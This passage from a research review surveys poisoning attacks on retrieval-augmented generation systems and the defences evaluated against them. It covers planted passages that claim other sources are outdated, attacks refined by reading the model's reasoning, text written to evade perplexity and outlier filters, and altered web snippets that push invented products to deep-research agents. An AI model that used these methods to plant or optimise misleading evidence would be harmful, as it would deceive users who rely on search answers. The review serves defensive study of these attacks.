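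With AstuteRAG, the results range from near-failure with Llama to near-complete protection with GPT-5.2. All five readers scored 89% or 90% on the unpoisoned corpus, so their ability to answer the questions cannot explain this range. They differ in how they respond to a passage that claims the answer has changed.

With Llama as the reader, AstuteRAG handles a bare contradiction well but an explained one badly. It cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG, which states the wrong answer and ignores the correct one, from 48% to 8%, but cut that of PURPOSE, which explains the contradiction, only from 82% to 71%. With GPT-5.2 as the reader, both success rates fell to 9%.

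The success rates of the step-by-step versions of the PURPOSE passage also differed far more against AstuteRAG than in a plain system. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reader, Wang and colleagues measured 12% for the bare statement of the wrong answer, 28% with the fitted event and 58% for the full passage.

DeepSeek-V3.2 may be a special case because it also supplied the attacker's facts, so they came from the same memory that AstuteRAG consulted. Llama did worse even without this disadvantage.

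GPT-5.2 is also vulnerable. On HotpotQA, the PARADOX attack succeeded on 41% of questions even with AstuteRAG in place, although PARADOX assumes that the attacker can see which documents the system retrieves. PURPOSE succeeded on 21%.

FaithfulRAG gave almost no protection against PURPOSE. It lowered the attack's success rate by 1 or 2 points with Llama and DeepSeek but raised it by 7 to 20 points with the other three readers. This is unsurprising, because FaithfulRAG is designed to stay faithful to retrieved text.

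MADAM-RAG's low figures overstate its resistance. With GPT-5.2 as the reader, 56% of its replies under attack supported neither answer, and its accuracy was low even without an attack. With Llama, its accuracy was normal without an attack, but under attack 30% of replies gave only the wrong answer and another 27% treated both answers as plausible.

A strong reader is not enough protection by itself, since PURPOSE succeeded on 67% of questions with GPT-5.2 in a plain system. The model seems to need both the ability to weigh the evidence and a procedure that makes it do so. Wang, Wan and colleagues had already warned that AstuteRAG depends on strong reasoning and may work less well with weaker models.

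Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 relies on its recalled information more than Llama does once it has written that information down. This would defeat planted updates, but it could also lead the system to reject real ones. Attack success rates cannot show whether the system is identifying false updates or resisting updates in general. A fair test would include questions whose answers have changed since the model's training ended.

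### Five defences against five attacks

*DenialRAG* covers more attacks and defences, with one planted passage and *k* = 5. Besides AstuteRAG, TrustRAG and RobustRAG, it tests rewording the user's question before the search ("Paraphrase") and telling the model to examine the retrieved text critically ("InstructRAG"). The table gives average success rates over six readers and three question sets:

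| Defence | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | Direct injection | CorruptRAG-AK | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| Paraphrase | 49% | 64% | 73% | 71% | 67% |
| TrustRAG | 50% | 44% | 64% | 61% | 44% |
| InstructRAG | 30% | 40% | 30% | 42% | 47% |
| AstuteRAG | 31% | 40% | 26% | 39% | 47% |
| RobustRAG | 19% | 19% | 19% | 20% | 18% |

Rewording the question barely helps, because the planted passage is still about the same subject, so the search still finds it. TrustRAG does little against PoisonedRAG, perhaps because its clustering step has only one planted passage to find.

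RobustRAG removes nearly all the difference between the attacks. DenialRAG beat PoisonedRAG by 23 points without a defence and by 0 points with RobustRAG. This would be expected if DenialRAG works by discrediting other sources, because a claim that those sources are wrong can change how a model reads them only if they are in the same prompt. Under RobustRAG the model reads each passage separately, so an elaborate denial and a bare falsehood each add one wrong answer to the count.

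Much of the remaining 18% to 20% may not come from the attacks. RobustRAG's average is 30% on HotpotQA, 15% on Natural Questions and 11% on MS MARCO, and the five attacks score about the same on each set. *DenialRAG* relies on string matching. In Dahal and Xiong's test, this method found the target answer in some HotpotQA replies even without poison. HotpotQA questions also often require facts from two articles, so separate reading should do worst on them.

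*DenialRAG* does not report how many questions each defended system still answered correctly, so it cannot show whether RobustRAG's protection reduces accuracy. Wang, Wan and colleagues had earlier tested RobustRAG on web search results with no deliberate attack. It was one point more accurate than a plain system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but eight points less accurate with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which often declined to answer.

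Averaging over the five attacks instead shows how much the results depend on the reader:

| Reader | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 70% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 21% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46% | 17% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 20% | 8% |

Telling the model to be critical helps newer reader models far more than older ones, which supports the hope that newer models will resist these documents better. AstuteRAG does not always protect newer models better. It protects GPT-5.2 best, but GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash less well than the older GPT-4o mini.

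The scoring method could be partly responsible. AstuteRAG has the model propose an answer for each group of passages before choosing one. If a reply includes the rejected answers, string matching counts the attack as successful even when the system chose correctly. The two studies' results for DeepSeek models on Natural Questions are consistent with this. In both studies, PoisonedRAG succeeded about half the time against a plain system. Against AstuteRAG, it succeeded 47% of the time in *DenialRAG*, but only 11% in the study by Wang and colleagues, who had a model judge which answer each reply supported. The studies used different DeepSeek versions, which may also explain some of the gap.

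GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash are the newest readers in these attack studies, and *DenialRAG* tested GPT-5.5 without a defence but not with one. The results therefore do not establish how well the leading models of late 2026 resist, with or without a conflict-handling system.

### When the attacker plants several passages

Wu and colleagues tested voting under much worse conditions. They planted five ADMIT passages among the ten that a GPT-4o fact-checker received, then had it judge the claim from each passage separately and take the majority verdict. Voting raised the attack's success rate on all four collections of claims, by an average of 21.3 points, from about 68% to about 89%.

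Wu and colleagues suggest that a clean passage often contains only part of the evidence, so the model returns "not enough information" when it reads that passage alone. An ADMIT passage contains everything needed for the false verdict. The attacker also wrote it to succeed beside opposing evidence, so misleading a model that reads it alone is easier. With five planted passages and at most five clean ones, the correct verdict can at best tie, and it loses the vote if even one clean passage is inconclusive.

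This is consistent with RobustRAG's guarantee, which applies only when useful clean passages outnumber planted ones, but it shows how badly voting can fail otherwise. Grouping similar passages before the vote, or choosing between groups as AstuteRAG does, reduced ADMIT's success but did not eliminate it.

Searching for more evidence did not protect the fact-checking agent that Wu and colleagues attacked. The attack succeeded 88% to 94% of the time, and on three of the four collections it succeeded more often than it did against a single search. At least 98% of the planted passages reached the agent, probably because each one begins with the kind of query that an agent writes. The agent received five passages per search, so planted passages could fill all five places. Searching again helps only if the new query retrieves other passages.

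### Readers that reason before answering

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem well suited to weighing conflicting sources. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They attacked 100 MS MARCO questions:

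| Attack | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence stating the wrong answer | 32% | 24% |
| Command to ignore the context and give the wrong answer | 65% | 32% |
| PoisonedRAG | 58% | 51% |
| Passage imitating the model's reasoning | 56% | 61% |

The reasoning model was much better at resisting commands. Its advantage against false information is less certain, since a 7- or 8-point difference on 100 questions could be due to chance.

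For the last row, Song and colleagues collected examples of the target model's reasoning and had another model write a passage in the same form. The passage reviews some evidence, appears to reconsider and then settles on the wrong answer. They suspect the model reading it mistakes it for its own earlier reasoning. The passage also ends with the marker that closes the model's reasoning, so some of its effect may come from that marker rather than the argument.

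*AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, develops the idea using a single planted passage and larger models. The attacker can now query the target system, read its reasoning and revise the passage up to three times. If the system did not retrieve the passage, the attacker makes it more relevant. If the system retrieved the passage but rejected it, the attacker looks for the evidence that persuaded the model and adds an argument against that evidence.

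| Reader | First draft, range over three question sets | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28–39% | 66–75% |
| Qwen3 | 34–47% | 71–80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21–39% | 52–71% |

Imitating the model's reasoning is therefore only modestly effective by itself, and most of the success comes from the feedback. Better retrieval accounts for part of the gain, but the success rate among retrieved passages also rose, from 31% to 67% for DeepSeek-R1 on Natural Questions. The revised passages worked about as well against the ordinary version of the small Qwen models (72%) as against the reasoning version (74%), so it is doubtful that they exploit a weakness specific to reasoning.

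An attacker who can see the model's reasoning can learn why each draft failed, so a system that hides its reasoning and limits repeated queries should be harder to attack this way. Passages revised against one model usually worked less well on the others, though some revised against GLM-4.5 did better on Qwen3.

Reasoning models were also vulnerable in Wu and colleagues' fact-checking tests. With five planted passages among ten, ADMIT succeeded on about 63% of claims with o1-mini, 71% with DeepSeek-R1 and 78% with QwQ. Among ordinary models, it succeeded on 68% with GPT-4o and 78% with Llama 3.3 70B.

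### Contradictions that waste computing time

An attacker can also slow down a system that tries to resolve contradictions, without needing to change its answers. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) plant a passage that makes a reasoning model reason for much longer but still answer correctly. Operators pay for the extra computation and users wait longer, but there is no wrong answer to reveal the attack.

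Several statements in the passage give different numbers for the same quantity, each with a plausible explanation, such as a different way of counting. The passage also includes a rule about how many of the statements are true, but no reading satisfies both the rule and the evidence in the passage, so the model keeps checking. The attacker then tries different writing styles on the target model and selects those that make it produce the most reasoning.

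Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested five commercial models on 200 numerical questions from each of two question sets, with one planted passage per question. The models used 5.3 to 24.7 times as many reasoning tokens as they did without the passage. On HotpotQA, the average rose from 447 to 3,376 for GPT-5.1 and from 2,252 to 55,665 for Qwen-Plus. The contradiction caused most of the increase, and the changes in style added less.

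Accuracy on the same questions also rose, from 72% to 81% for GPT-5.1 and from 50% to 75% for DeepSeek-R1. These gains do not show that longer reasoning helped, because the attacker ties one of the statements to a reference answer, so the planted passage may have supplied the correct number.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues also tried three instructions to reason briefly and a filter similar to TrustRAG's. All of them reduced token use, but none brought it back to normal. On HotpotQA, the filter cut the increase in token use from 20.8 times to 5.3 times for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 10.4 times to 8.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best result was for GPT-5.1 with a fixed limit on reasoning length, which still used about twice as many tokens as without the attack.

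## Whether optimised passages can be recognised or traced

AstuteRAG and RobustRAG limit the effect of a planted passage without having to identify it. Identifying it would be more useful, because the operator could then delete it and protect every later answer. A defender can examine the passage's wording, compare it with the other retrieved passages, or check where it came from. The first two checks often expose crude attacks. The attacks best at changing answers mostly use fluent prose, but many still begin with a copy of the question, which is easy to detect.

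### Odd wording

The usual test for text like the jumbled opening of a white-box PoisonedRAG passage is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. For a passage of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish scores much higher than ordinary prose, so a filter can reject passages above some threshold.

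Attackers can largely avoid this problem by having a language model write the whole passage. Wang and colleagues measured average perplexities of 17.8 for AuthChain, 22.6 for PURPOSE, 37.3 for PoisonedRAG and 42.4 for PARADOX across three scoring models and three question sets. They give no figure for clean passages, so their results can be used to rank the attacks but not to estimate how many passages a filter would catch. Perplexity also depends heavily on the scoring model. PURPOSE's passages for Natural Questions scored 46.9 with GPT-2 and 8.9 with Mistral.

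Passages with low perplexity can still read unnaturally. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) showed this with an earlier attack called BEAST. A perplexity threshold that 99% of real documents would pass caught 40.0% of BEAST's passages. Rejecting passages that GPT-4o rated below 2 on a readability scale of 0 to 5 caught 81.8%. About 3% of the genuine documents in MS MARCO would also fail the readability test.

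Their own attack is designed to pass both filters. A language model proposes next tokens, and the attacker keeps the continuations that score best for readability and similarity to the target questions. The perplexity filter caught 13.3% of these passages and the readability filter caught none. However, some of the planted text contains an explicit command to the reader model, so a detector for injected instructions might still find it.

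Detectors did poorly against ADMIT, the attack on fact-checking systems in which the attacker tests passages alongside contrary evidence. Wu and colleagues ran FakeWatch, a fake-news classifier, on 2,000 ADMIT passages and 2,000 clean ones. It flagged 53 of the poisoned passages and 2 of the clean ones. Counting shared words did not separate the two groups cleanly either. The best anomaly detector in a standard software library told 100 ADMIT passages from 100 clean ones with 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That figure probably overstates the detector's accuracy, because it is the best of many results on a small sample.

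Tests with equal numbers of poisoned and clean passages also make it easy to overlook how many false alarms a detector would raise in a full corpus. FakeWatch wrongly flagged one clean passage in a thousand. At that rate it would flag about 2,700 clean passages in the Natural Questions corpus, far more than the handful an attacker needs to plant. Checking only the retrieved passages is more practical, because a planted passage may then be among just five or ten.

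### The copied question

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple detector. It slides a window the length of the user's question along each retrieved passage and discards the passage if the text in any window is more than 80% similar to the question. Across three open models and three question sets, the detector cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a prompt injection attack to below 12%. With unpoisoned corpora, it lowered accuracy by less than one point on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and by 2.5 to 3.3 points on MS MARCO.

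These attacks still mostly failed when they paraphrased the question. Jung and colleagues planted paraphrased versions on HotpotQA and replaced the detector with a small language model that also looks for paraphrases. No earlier attack succeeded more than 8.2% of the time.

This makes some of the attack results described earlier less impressive. PURPOSE passages also begin with the question, so such a detector should catch many of them, however well they fit the known facts. ADMIT passages begin with search queries, and all the passages for one claim share the same queries, which might also help to identify them. The attacker could leave the question out, but the tests of CorruptRAG showed that including it helps with persuasion as well as retrieval.

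Copying the question also makes planted passages resemble one another. Suppose that $n$ planted passages have vectors $x_j$ with average $c$, and that the question's vector is $q$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert x_j-q\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert x_j-c\rVert^2+\lVert c-q\rVert^2$$

The left side measures how far the passages are from the question, and the first term on the right measures how spread out they are. The spread cannot exceed the distance from the question, so passages that are all very close to the question must form a tight cluster. Defences such as TrustRAG look for these clusters.

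The CamoDocs attack is designed to leave neither trace. The attacker has a language model write harmless and false drafts about the question, then cuts the drafts into pieces and pairs each harmless piece with a false one. A gradient search replaces words in the harmless pieces to push their vectors apart, while GPT-2 screens out the replacements that damage readability most. The attacker leaves the false pieces unchanged and joins each to its harmless partner.

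The table shows success rates on HotpotQA with GPT-5.4-mini as the reader. Isolation Forest discards the two most unusual of the five retrieved passages, and the language-model filter evaluates each passage separately.

| Attack | Question detector | Isolation Forest | Language-model filter | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 9% | 62% | 63% | 6% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 6% | 56% | 75% | 19% |
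| CamoDocs | 76% | 76% | 70% | 24% |
| CamoDocs with the question added | 10% | 75% | 71% | 8% |

CamoDocs relies on the number of planted passages as well as on their disguise. The attacker plants ten passages per question, and the system retrieves five. In a related test with Llama 3.1 8B, planted passages made up 94% of those retrieved, so an outlier detector had almost no clean text to compare them with. Leaving out the question also makes the attack less successful on other question sets. With the question detector in place, CamoDocs succeeded on only 39% to 40% of Natural Questions items and 26% to 28% of MS MARCO items across the three open models.

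CamoDocs passages are not very natural either. One, supposedly about a rock compilation, mentions Skype, Snapchat and PowerShell. Their average GPT-2 perplexity on HotpotQA is about 400, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 81.5 for PoisonedRAG with the same model and question set. Jung and colleagues report that CamoDocs passes a perplexity filter, but they set the threshold at the highest value among the clean retrieved passages, which works out at about 20,500. A filter set to pass 99% of genuine documents would be much harder to evade.

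### Comparing a passage with its neighbours

TrustRAG was the best defence against CamoDocs, but it can remove so much genuine evidence that retrieval barely helps. Jung and colleagues tested it without any attack on NeoQA, whose questions about invented news events cannot be answered from a model's memory. TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, compared with 3% for a model given no documents. Changing the clustering threshold never raised accuracy above 13%. Genuine articles about the same event also resemble one another, which is probably why TrustRAG removed them. On HotpotQA, where the model can answer many questions from memory, accuracy fell only from 49% to 44%.

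A newer filter called GLAD relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that pieces of genuine evidence resemble each other and planted evidence differs from them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) developed GLAD and a dataset of 58,385 false sentences, which they released in full. They used a language model to write five false sentences for each training claim in two fact-checking collections, with tactics such as inventing an authority or asserting that no evidence exists. These made up 3.1% of the evidence in one collection and 7.4% in the other.

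GLAD first scores how well each of the $k$ retrieved sentences fits with the rest, using their vectors $v_i$:

$$\mathrm{coherence}_i=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

It combines this with a measure of how far the sentence's vocabulary differs from that of the largest group, then keeps the ten least suspicious of twenty sentences. The table gives the share of planted sentences that each method removed, with ranges covering two retrievers:

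| Method | Three-verdict collection | Six-verdict collection |
|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | 27–29% | 35–38% |
| TrustRAG | 68–72% | 54–55% |
| GLAD, vocabulary only | 17–18% | 25–27% |
| GLAD, vectors only | 74–78% | 57–58% |
| GLAD, both | 85–86% | 70–72% |

GLAD's 70% is 20 points better than chance, since discarding ten of the twenty sentences at random would remove half of the planted ones on average. RAGDefender, an earlier filter with a reported 94% against less fluent attacks, did worse than chance here. GLAD's vocabulary measure also did worse than chance by itself, but adding it to the vector measure improved the results. GLAD also discards genuine evidence. If four of the twenty sentences are planted and it catches three, the other seven it discards are genuine.

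That loss did little harm in these tests. Without an attack, using GLAD changed F1 (a classification score from 0 to 1) by at most 0.012. On the six-verdict collection, contamination cut F1 from about 0.27 to 0.14, and GLAD raised it back to about 0.24. On the three-verdict collection, contamination did too little damage for the recovery to be informative.

The attack also differs from ordinary corpus poisoning because Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the evidence used to train the classifier, and tested it with clean evidence. One model wrote all the false sentences, with no information about GLAD. Qazi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the filter could match the vocabulary of the genuine evidence.

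*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* reports that attacks work better when the planted passage's vector lies closer to those of the clean passages. The most damaging passages may therefore be the ones GLAD is least likely to flag. The result also gives some support to the fitting view, although passages with similar vectors can still disagree on the facts.

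SDAG, the defence in the same paper, keeps retrieved passages from influencing one another and does not try to detect the planted one. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw on every token before it, so a planted passage can affect how the model represents the clean passages that follow. SDAG lets the tokens in a passage draw only on that passage and the task instructions, while the question and the answer can still draw on everything. Developers can add this restriction without retraining the model, but they need control over its internal attention, so they cannot use it with closed models offered only through an interface.

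The main tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from each of three question sets, and PoisonedRAG passages placed directly in the prompt. SDAG consistently outperformed earlier defences when there was one planted passage. When there were several, combining SDAG with another defence worked best. SDAG reduced accuracy when there was no attack, but brief fine-tuning recovered the loss. Because the model still draws on all the passages as it writes, it might be swayed by a claim that the other sources are outdated. The tests did not cover this, because PoisonedRAG passages contain no such claim.

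### Checking the source and the claimed update

The best attacks on capable readers often depend on a claim that can be checked, such as that a record was recently corrected. Wang and colleagues recommend checking whether a claimed update is traceable and valid for the date in question, but they do not test this. Wu and colleagues note that real fact-checkers use the source, publisher and date, which their experiments leave out.

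A provenance check establishes who published a passage and whether they are a credible source for its content. It needs information that the attacker cannot write, such as the web address a crawler recorded, the account that uploaded a file or the page's edit history. If an unknown website attributes a new cast list to a national film archive, the system can give the list little weight until it finds the same list at the archive.

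Provenance checks fail when the attacker uses a trusted channel, such as a Wikipedia page or an employee's account. Qazi and colleagues cite research showing that, for under $60, an attacker could get material into widely used datasets by exploiting expired web domains or by timing Wikipedia edits to coincide with a snapshot. An expired domain may still have its previous owner's good reputation. Strict provenance rules can also exclude a new but honest source.

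Checking the update itself takes more work. For the Willoughby question, a system would first consider whether the answer could have changed, then look for the supposed studio contracts at the named archive and for independent reports. The first step alone would expose many of the passages in these experiments, but people sometimes correct old records. In 2024, for example, Major League Baseball added Negro Leagues statistics to its records, which changed the all-time leader in batting average. A system that rejected every revision of a settled fact would name the wrong leader.

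The later steps require sources outside the poisoned corpus. Those sources may not mention the event, either because it never happened or because it is too recent. For a company's internal documents, there may be no independent record to check against.

### Tracing a wrong answer

Tracing begins after someone has reported a wrong answer. RAGForensics, a method from 2025, retrieves passages for the affected question in rounds and has a language model judge which ones are likely to be poisoned. RAGOrigin scores candidate passages by their retrieval rank, their relevance and their influence on the answer, then uses clustering to separate the passages likely to be responsible from the rest. Knowing the wrong answer gives these methods a large advantage over filters applied in advance. For example, a fluent paragraph about Hugh Grant may look normal, but it is easy to find once someone has reported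 that "Hugh Grant" is wrong.

Tracing a passage depends on somebody noticing a wrong answer, but people usually ask a question because they do not know the answer. The attacker may have achieved the goal long before anyone complains. The operator also needs a record of what the system retrieved, because the corpus may have changed since then.

Asking the model how much a passage influenced its answer is unreliable, as Naphade found. Removing the passage and running the question again is better, but if the attacker planted five, the other four may still produce the same wrong answer. The investigator then has to remove passages in groups. Even a successful trace shows only which text caused the error, not whether it was planted, because an outdated page written in good faith can cause the same error.

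### Passages that are true but one-sided

All these methods have trouble with an attacker who plants nothing false. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, using 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. They had a language model write 588 documents based on real sources, half supporting each side, and planted one side's documents at a time. Human reviewers checked 252 of them and judged that all 252 clearly took the intended side and made claims their sources supported.

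Yang and colleagues scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the reader, the average score was 0.04 on the unpoisoned corpus. When planted documents made up about 19% of the argumentative documents on each topic, the average moved to 0.37 or −0.33, depending on which side the attacker supported. Smaller shares of planted documents moved the average less, but in the same direction. Four models from other companies also shifted towards the planted side.

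When the planted documents are accurate but selected to favour one side, a fact-checker has nothing to correct. The documents also need not contradict the genuine ones, since a true statement about a policy's costs is compatible with a true statement about its benefits. Tracing does not help much either, because the bias comes from the selection as a whole and no single document is responsible for a false answer.

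The proposed remedy uses a small classifier to label each retrieved document by its stance, then selects two in favour, two against and one neutral where possible. It also gives the reader model a warning that the evidence may be unbalanced. At the highest level of poisoning, this brought both averages to within 0.03 of zero, although about one of the five selected documents was still planted.

The number of planted documents that got through was not a good guide to the bias. When the attacker planted opposing documents, a standard method that selects for varied content let through slightly fewer of them than balanced selection did (0.90 per question against 0.99). But its answers leaned further towards the attacker's side, averaging −0.15, compared with 0.04 for balanced selection without the extra instruction.

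Balanced selection suits questions on which informed people disagree, but it could help an attacker when a question has one correct answer. For the Willoughby question, it would reserve two of the five places for passages that name Hugh Grant.

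## How optimised attacks change the threat outside the laboratory

Real attackers target answers that bring money or influence, such as an airline's phone number or the best supplement for an ailment, rather than trivia such as who acted in a 1995 film. Optimisation helps them only if the system would otherwise find good evidence and use it. Where good evidence is missing, an unoptimised falsehood or an honest mistake may be enough to mislead the system.

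### Honest errors, naive poison and optimised contradictions

| | Honest error or outdated page | Naive poison | Optimised contradiction | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages needed | None planted, though copies may spread | One can work, several help | Often one | A weaker passage needs more copies to have the same effect |
| Knowledge needed | None | The subject | The likely question, and often the correct answer | Nobody can copy a question or reject an answer without knowing it |
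| Effect beside good evidence | Moderate | Moderate | Often strong in plain systems | An optimised passage can give the reader model a reason to disregard other sources |
| Visibility | Looks ordinary | Looks like an honest error | Often includes the question or claims a surprising update | The features that make a passage effective also give a detector something to find |
| Effort per question | None | One short text | From a filled-in template to dozens of tested drafts | A language model does the writing, so most of the extra cost is research and testing |
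| Likely source | Anyone | Spammers, pranksters, opportunistic fraudsters | Marketers, organised fraudsters, propagandists | Extra work pays only when a particular answer is valuable |

The last row is an inference from motive and cost. The first column matters because a system can fail in the same way without an attacker. For example, Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after finding an 11-year-old joke on Reddit (mentioned in Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*).

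An outdated page can be harder to exclude than a planted one because it may come from a respected publisher and pass every source check. But nobody rewrites it to evade a new filter, so a defence that works against it should keep working.

### What laboratory tests leave out

Most poisoning experiments rank passages only by how well their text matches the question. A web search engine also uses a site's reputation, so a new page on an unknown domain may never reach the reader model, however well the attacker words it. The page also competes with billions of others in a web index, while the Wikipedia corpus in many of these experiments holds under 3 million passages.

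Test prompts usually leave out dates and publishers, so the reader model can't use them to discount a doubtful source. But ranking sources by reputation can help an attacker who posts on a well-known site.

Moderators may remove planted text before a search engine indexes it, but it is unclear how often this happens. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did not measure it, though they cite a case from Chinese Wikipedia in which one editor's hundreds of invented articles on Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade.

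An attacker faces fewer of these obstacles in a company's internal document store, because it is small and often nobody ranks its files by reputation. The difficulty is getting write access.

### Passages cut into pieces

Real systems usually cut documents into chunks before indexing them. If a boundary falls in the middle of a planted passage, the copied question may end up in one chunk and the false answer in the next. The retriever then returns the first chunk but may miss the second, so the false answer may never reach the model. Many experiments use very short documents, which avoids this problem.

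Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, trained a small language model to write false passages that survive chunking and reworded questions. During training, each passage $p$ earns a reward with four parts:

$$R(p)=R_{\mathrm{ret}}(p)+R_{\mathrm{gen}}(p)+R_{\mathrm{lex}}(p)+R_{\mathrm{ppl}}(p)$$

The first part measures how closely the passage matches the question, and the second whether a stand-in reader gives the target answer after seeing only that passage. The third repeats both tests with rewordings of the question. The last rewards fluent text. To imitate chunking, the researchers split the passage at a random point into $p_1$ and $p_2$ and use the better half's score:

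$$\max\big(R(p_1),\,R(p_2)\big)$$

The model therefore learns to write passages in which at least one half still works after a cut.

Hu and colleagues tested Confundo on systems that split documents into 128-token chunks and passed the top three to the reader model. They planted one passage per question. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B as the reader, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time and AuthChain, the next best attack, 54%. Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success rate by only 7%, but reduced the other attacks' rates by 40% to 50%. Zou and colleagues had measured a much smaller reduction for PoisonedRAG, but they planted five passages per question.

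Confundo also worked on systems unlike those it had trained against. Its success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across several reader models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a reranker re-sorted the results, the rate fell to 78%, compared with 55% for AuthChain.

Some of this advantage may come from Confundo's shorter passages, which average 31 words, compared with 115 for AuthChain. In English, 115 words usually come to more than 128 tokens, so an AuthChain passage would rarely fit in one chunk. CorruptRAG-AK would be a fairer comparison because its false text is about 30 words long, but it was not among the four attacks included.

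The Confundo passage that Hu and colleagues print states the wrong answer three times in three short sentences. It does not mention the correct answer or explain why other sources might be wrong. The training also never includes contrary evidence in the stand-in reader's input. Confundo's success suggests that, in a system with small chunks and only three retrieved passages, a short, direct claim can work without discrediting other sources. It does not show whether such a claim would beat several passages that clearly state the correct answer.

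### Attackers who do not know the question

Confundo still assumes the attacker knows roughly what people will ask. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and also assumes the attacker knows nothing about the retriever. The paradox is that systems cite their sources to earn users' trust, but those citations show attackers where to publish.

The attacker collects documents from a cited site that accepts uploads and uses a language model to reduce each one to simple statements linking two things. The attacker then negates the links, shuffles the names among the statements, and has the model write a new document from the result. The new document keeps the original vocabulary, which helps keyword-based retrievers find it. The attacker aims to lower accuracy in general, without choosing a wrong answer for any question.

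The damage in offline tests was mostly small. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about 21% with the Contriever retriever, but by only 2% to 4% with the other three. On Natural Questions, it fell by about 10% with a keyword retriever and by 2% to 5% with the rest.

Choi and colleagues then tried the attack on ChatGPT and Perplexity, using real websites. Some questions were about people the researchers had invented, for whom they had first published accurate profiles on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger, and the others were about rare species. Both systems answered every question correctly before the researchers published the contradictory documents.

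| Subject | System | Poisoned documents retrieved | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | ChatGPT | 99% | 5% |
| Invented people | Perplexity | 99% | 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 85% |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 85% |

The planted documents were crude. One says an architect "obstructed" a project that the original profile credits him with creating, and gives no reason to prefer the new version. It worked even though the researchers' prompt told the systems to compare sources and favour reliable ones. But the people were invented and the researchers had written both the true and the false documents, so there was no independent evidence about them.

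The attack was far less effective on the species, which other sources also covered. In one published example, Perplexity replied that sources disagreed about the shape of a frog's snout, which is less harmful than a confident error. The tests used only five questions per subject and older versions of both systems. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a large search index or a filter for trustworthy sites would weaken the attack.

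### Short comments on pages that agents already read

An attacker can add text to a page that already ranks well instead of getting a new page ranked. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov at Cornell Tech tested such an attack, WARP, on deep-research agents, which run many web searches for one question and write a report with citations.

The attacker cannot predict an agent's searches but can look for pages that keep appearing in them. For a page $u$ and a set of related questions, the researchers define its recurrence as

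$$\rho(u)=\frac{\text{number of questions for which the agent retrieves } u}{\text{number of questions in the set}}$$

Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as dating apps, local restaurants and how to cancel a broadband contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where the public supplies the content. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

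The researchers' software intercepted the search results and added a sentence of about 13 words, recommending an invented product or business, to the short summary of one frequently retrieved page. The researchers posted nothing online. GPT-4o mini, which also wrote the agents' reports, wrote the sentence with access to some of the users' questions, so the attack involved some optimisation.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invented product, all runs | Reports naming it, when the agent retrieved the page |
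|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% matches the last column. The middle column would matter more to an attacker because it includes the runs where the search did not return the page.

Adding the sentence directly to the summary favours the attacker, because a search engine might show a different part of the page. The researchers therefore also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words of false text at the end and three altered pages instead of one. The false text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but they still named the product in 30% to 53% of the reports where they had retrieved an altered page.

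The attack's success varied widely by topic. When agents had retrieved the altered page, a fake roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of their reports, while a fake cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the altered page, probably because health organisations' sites dominated the search results.

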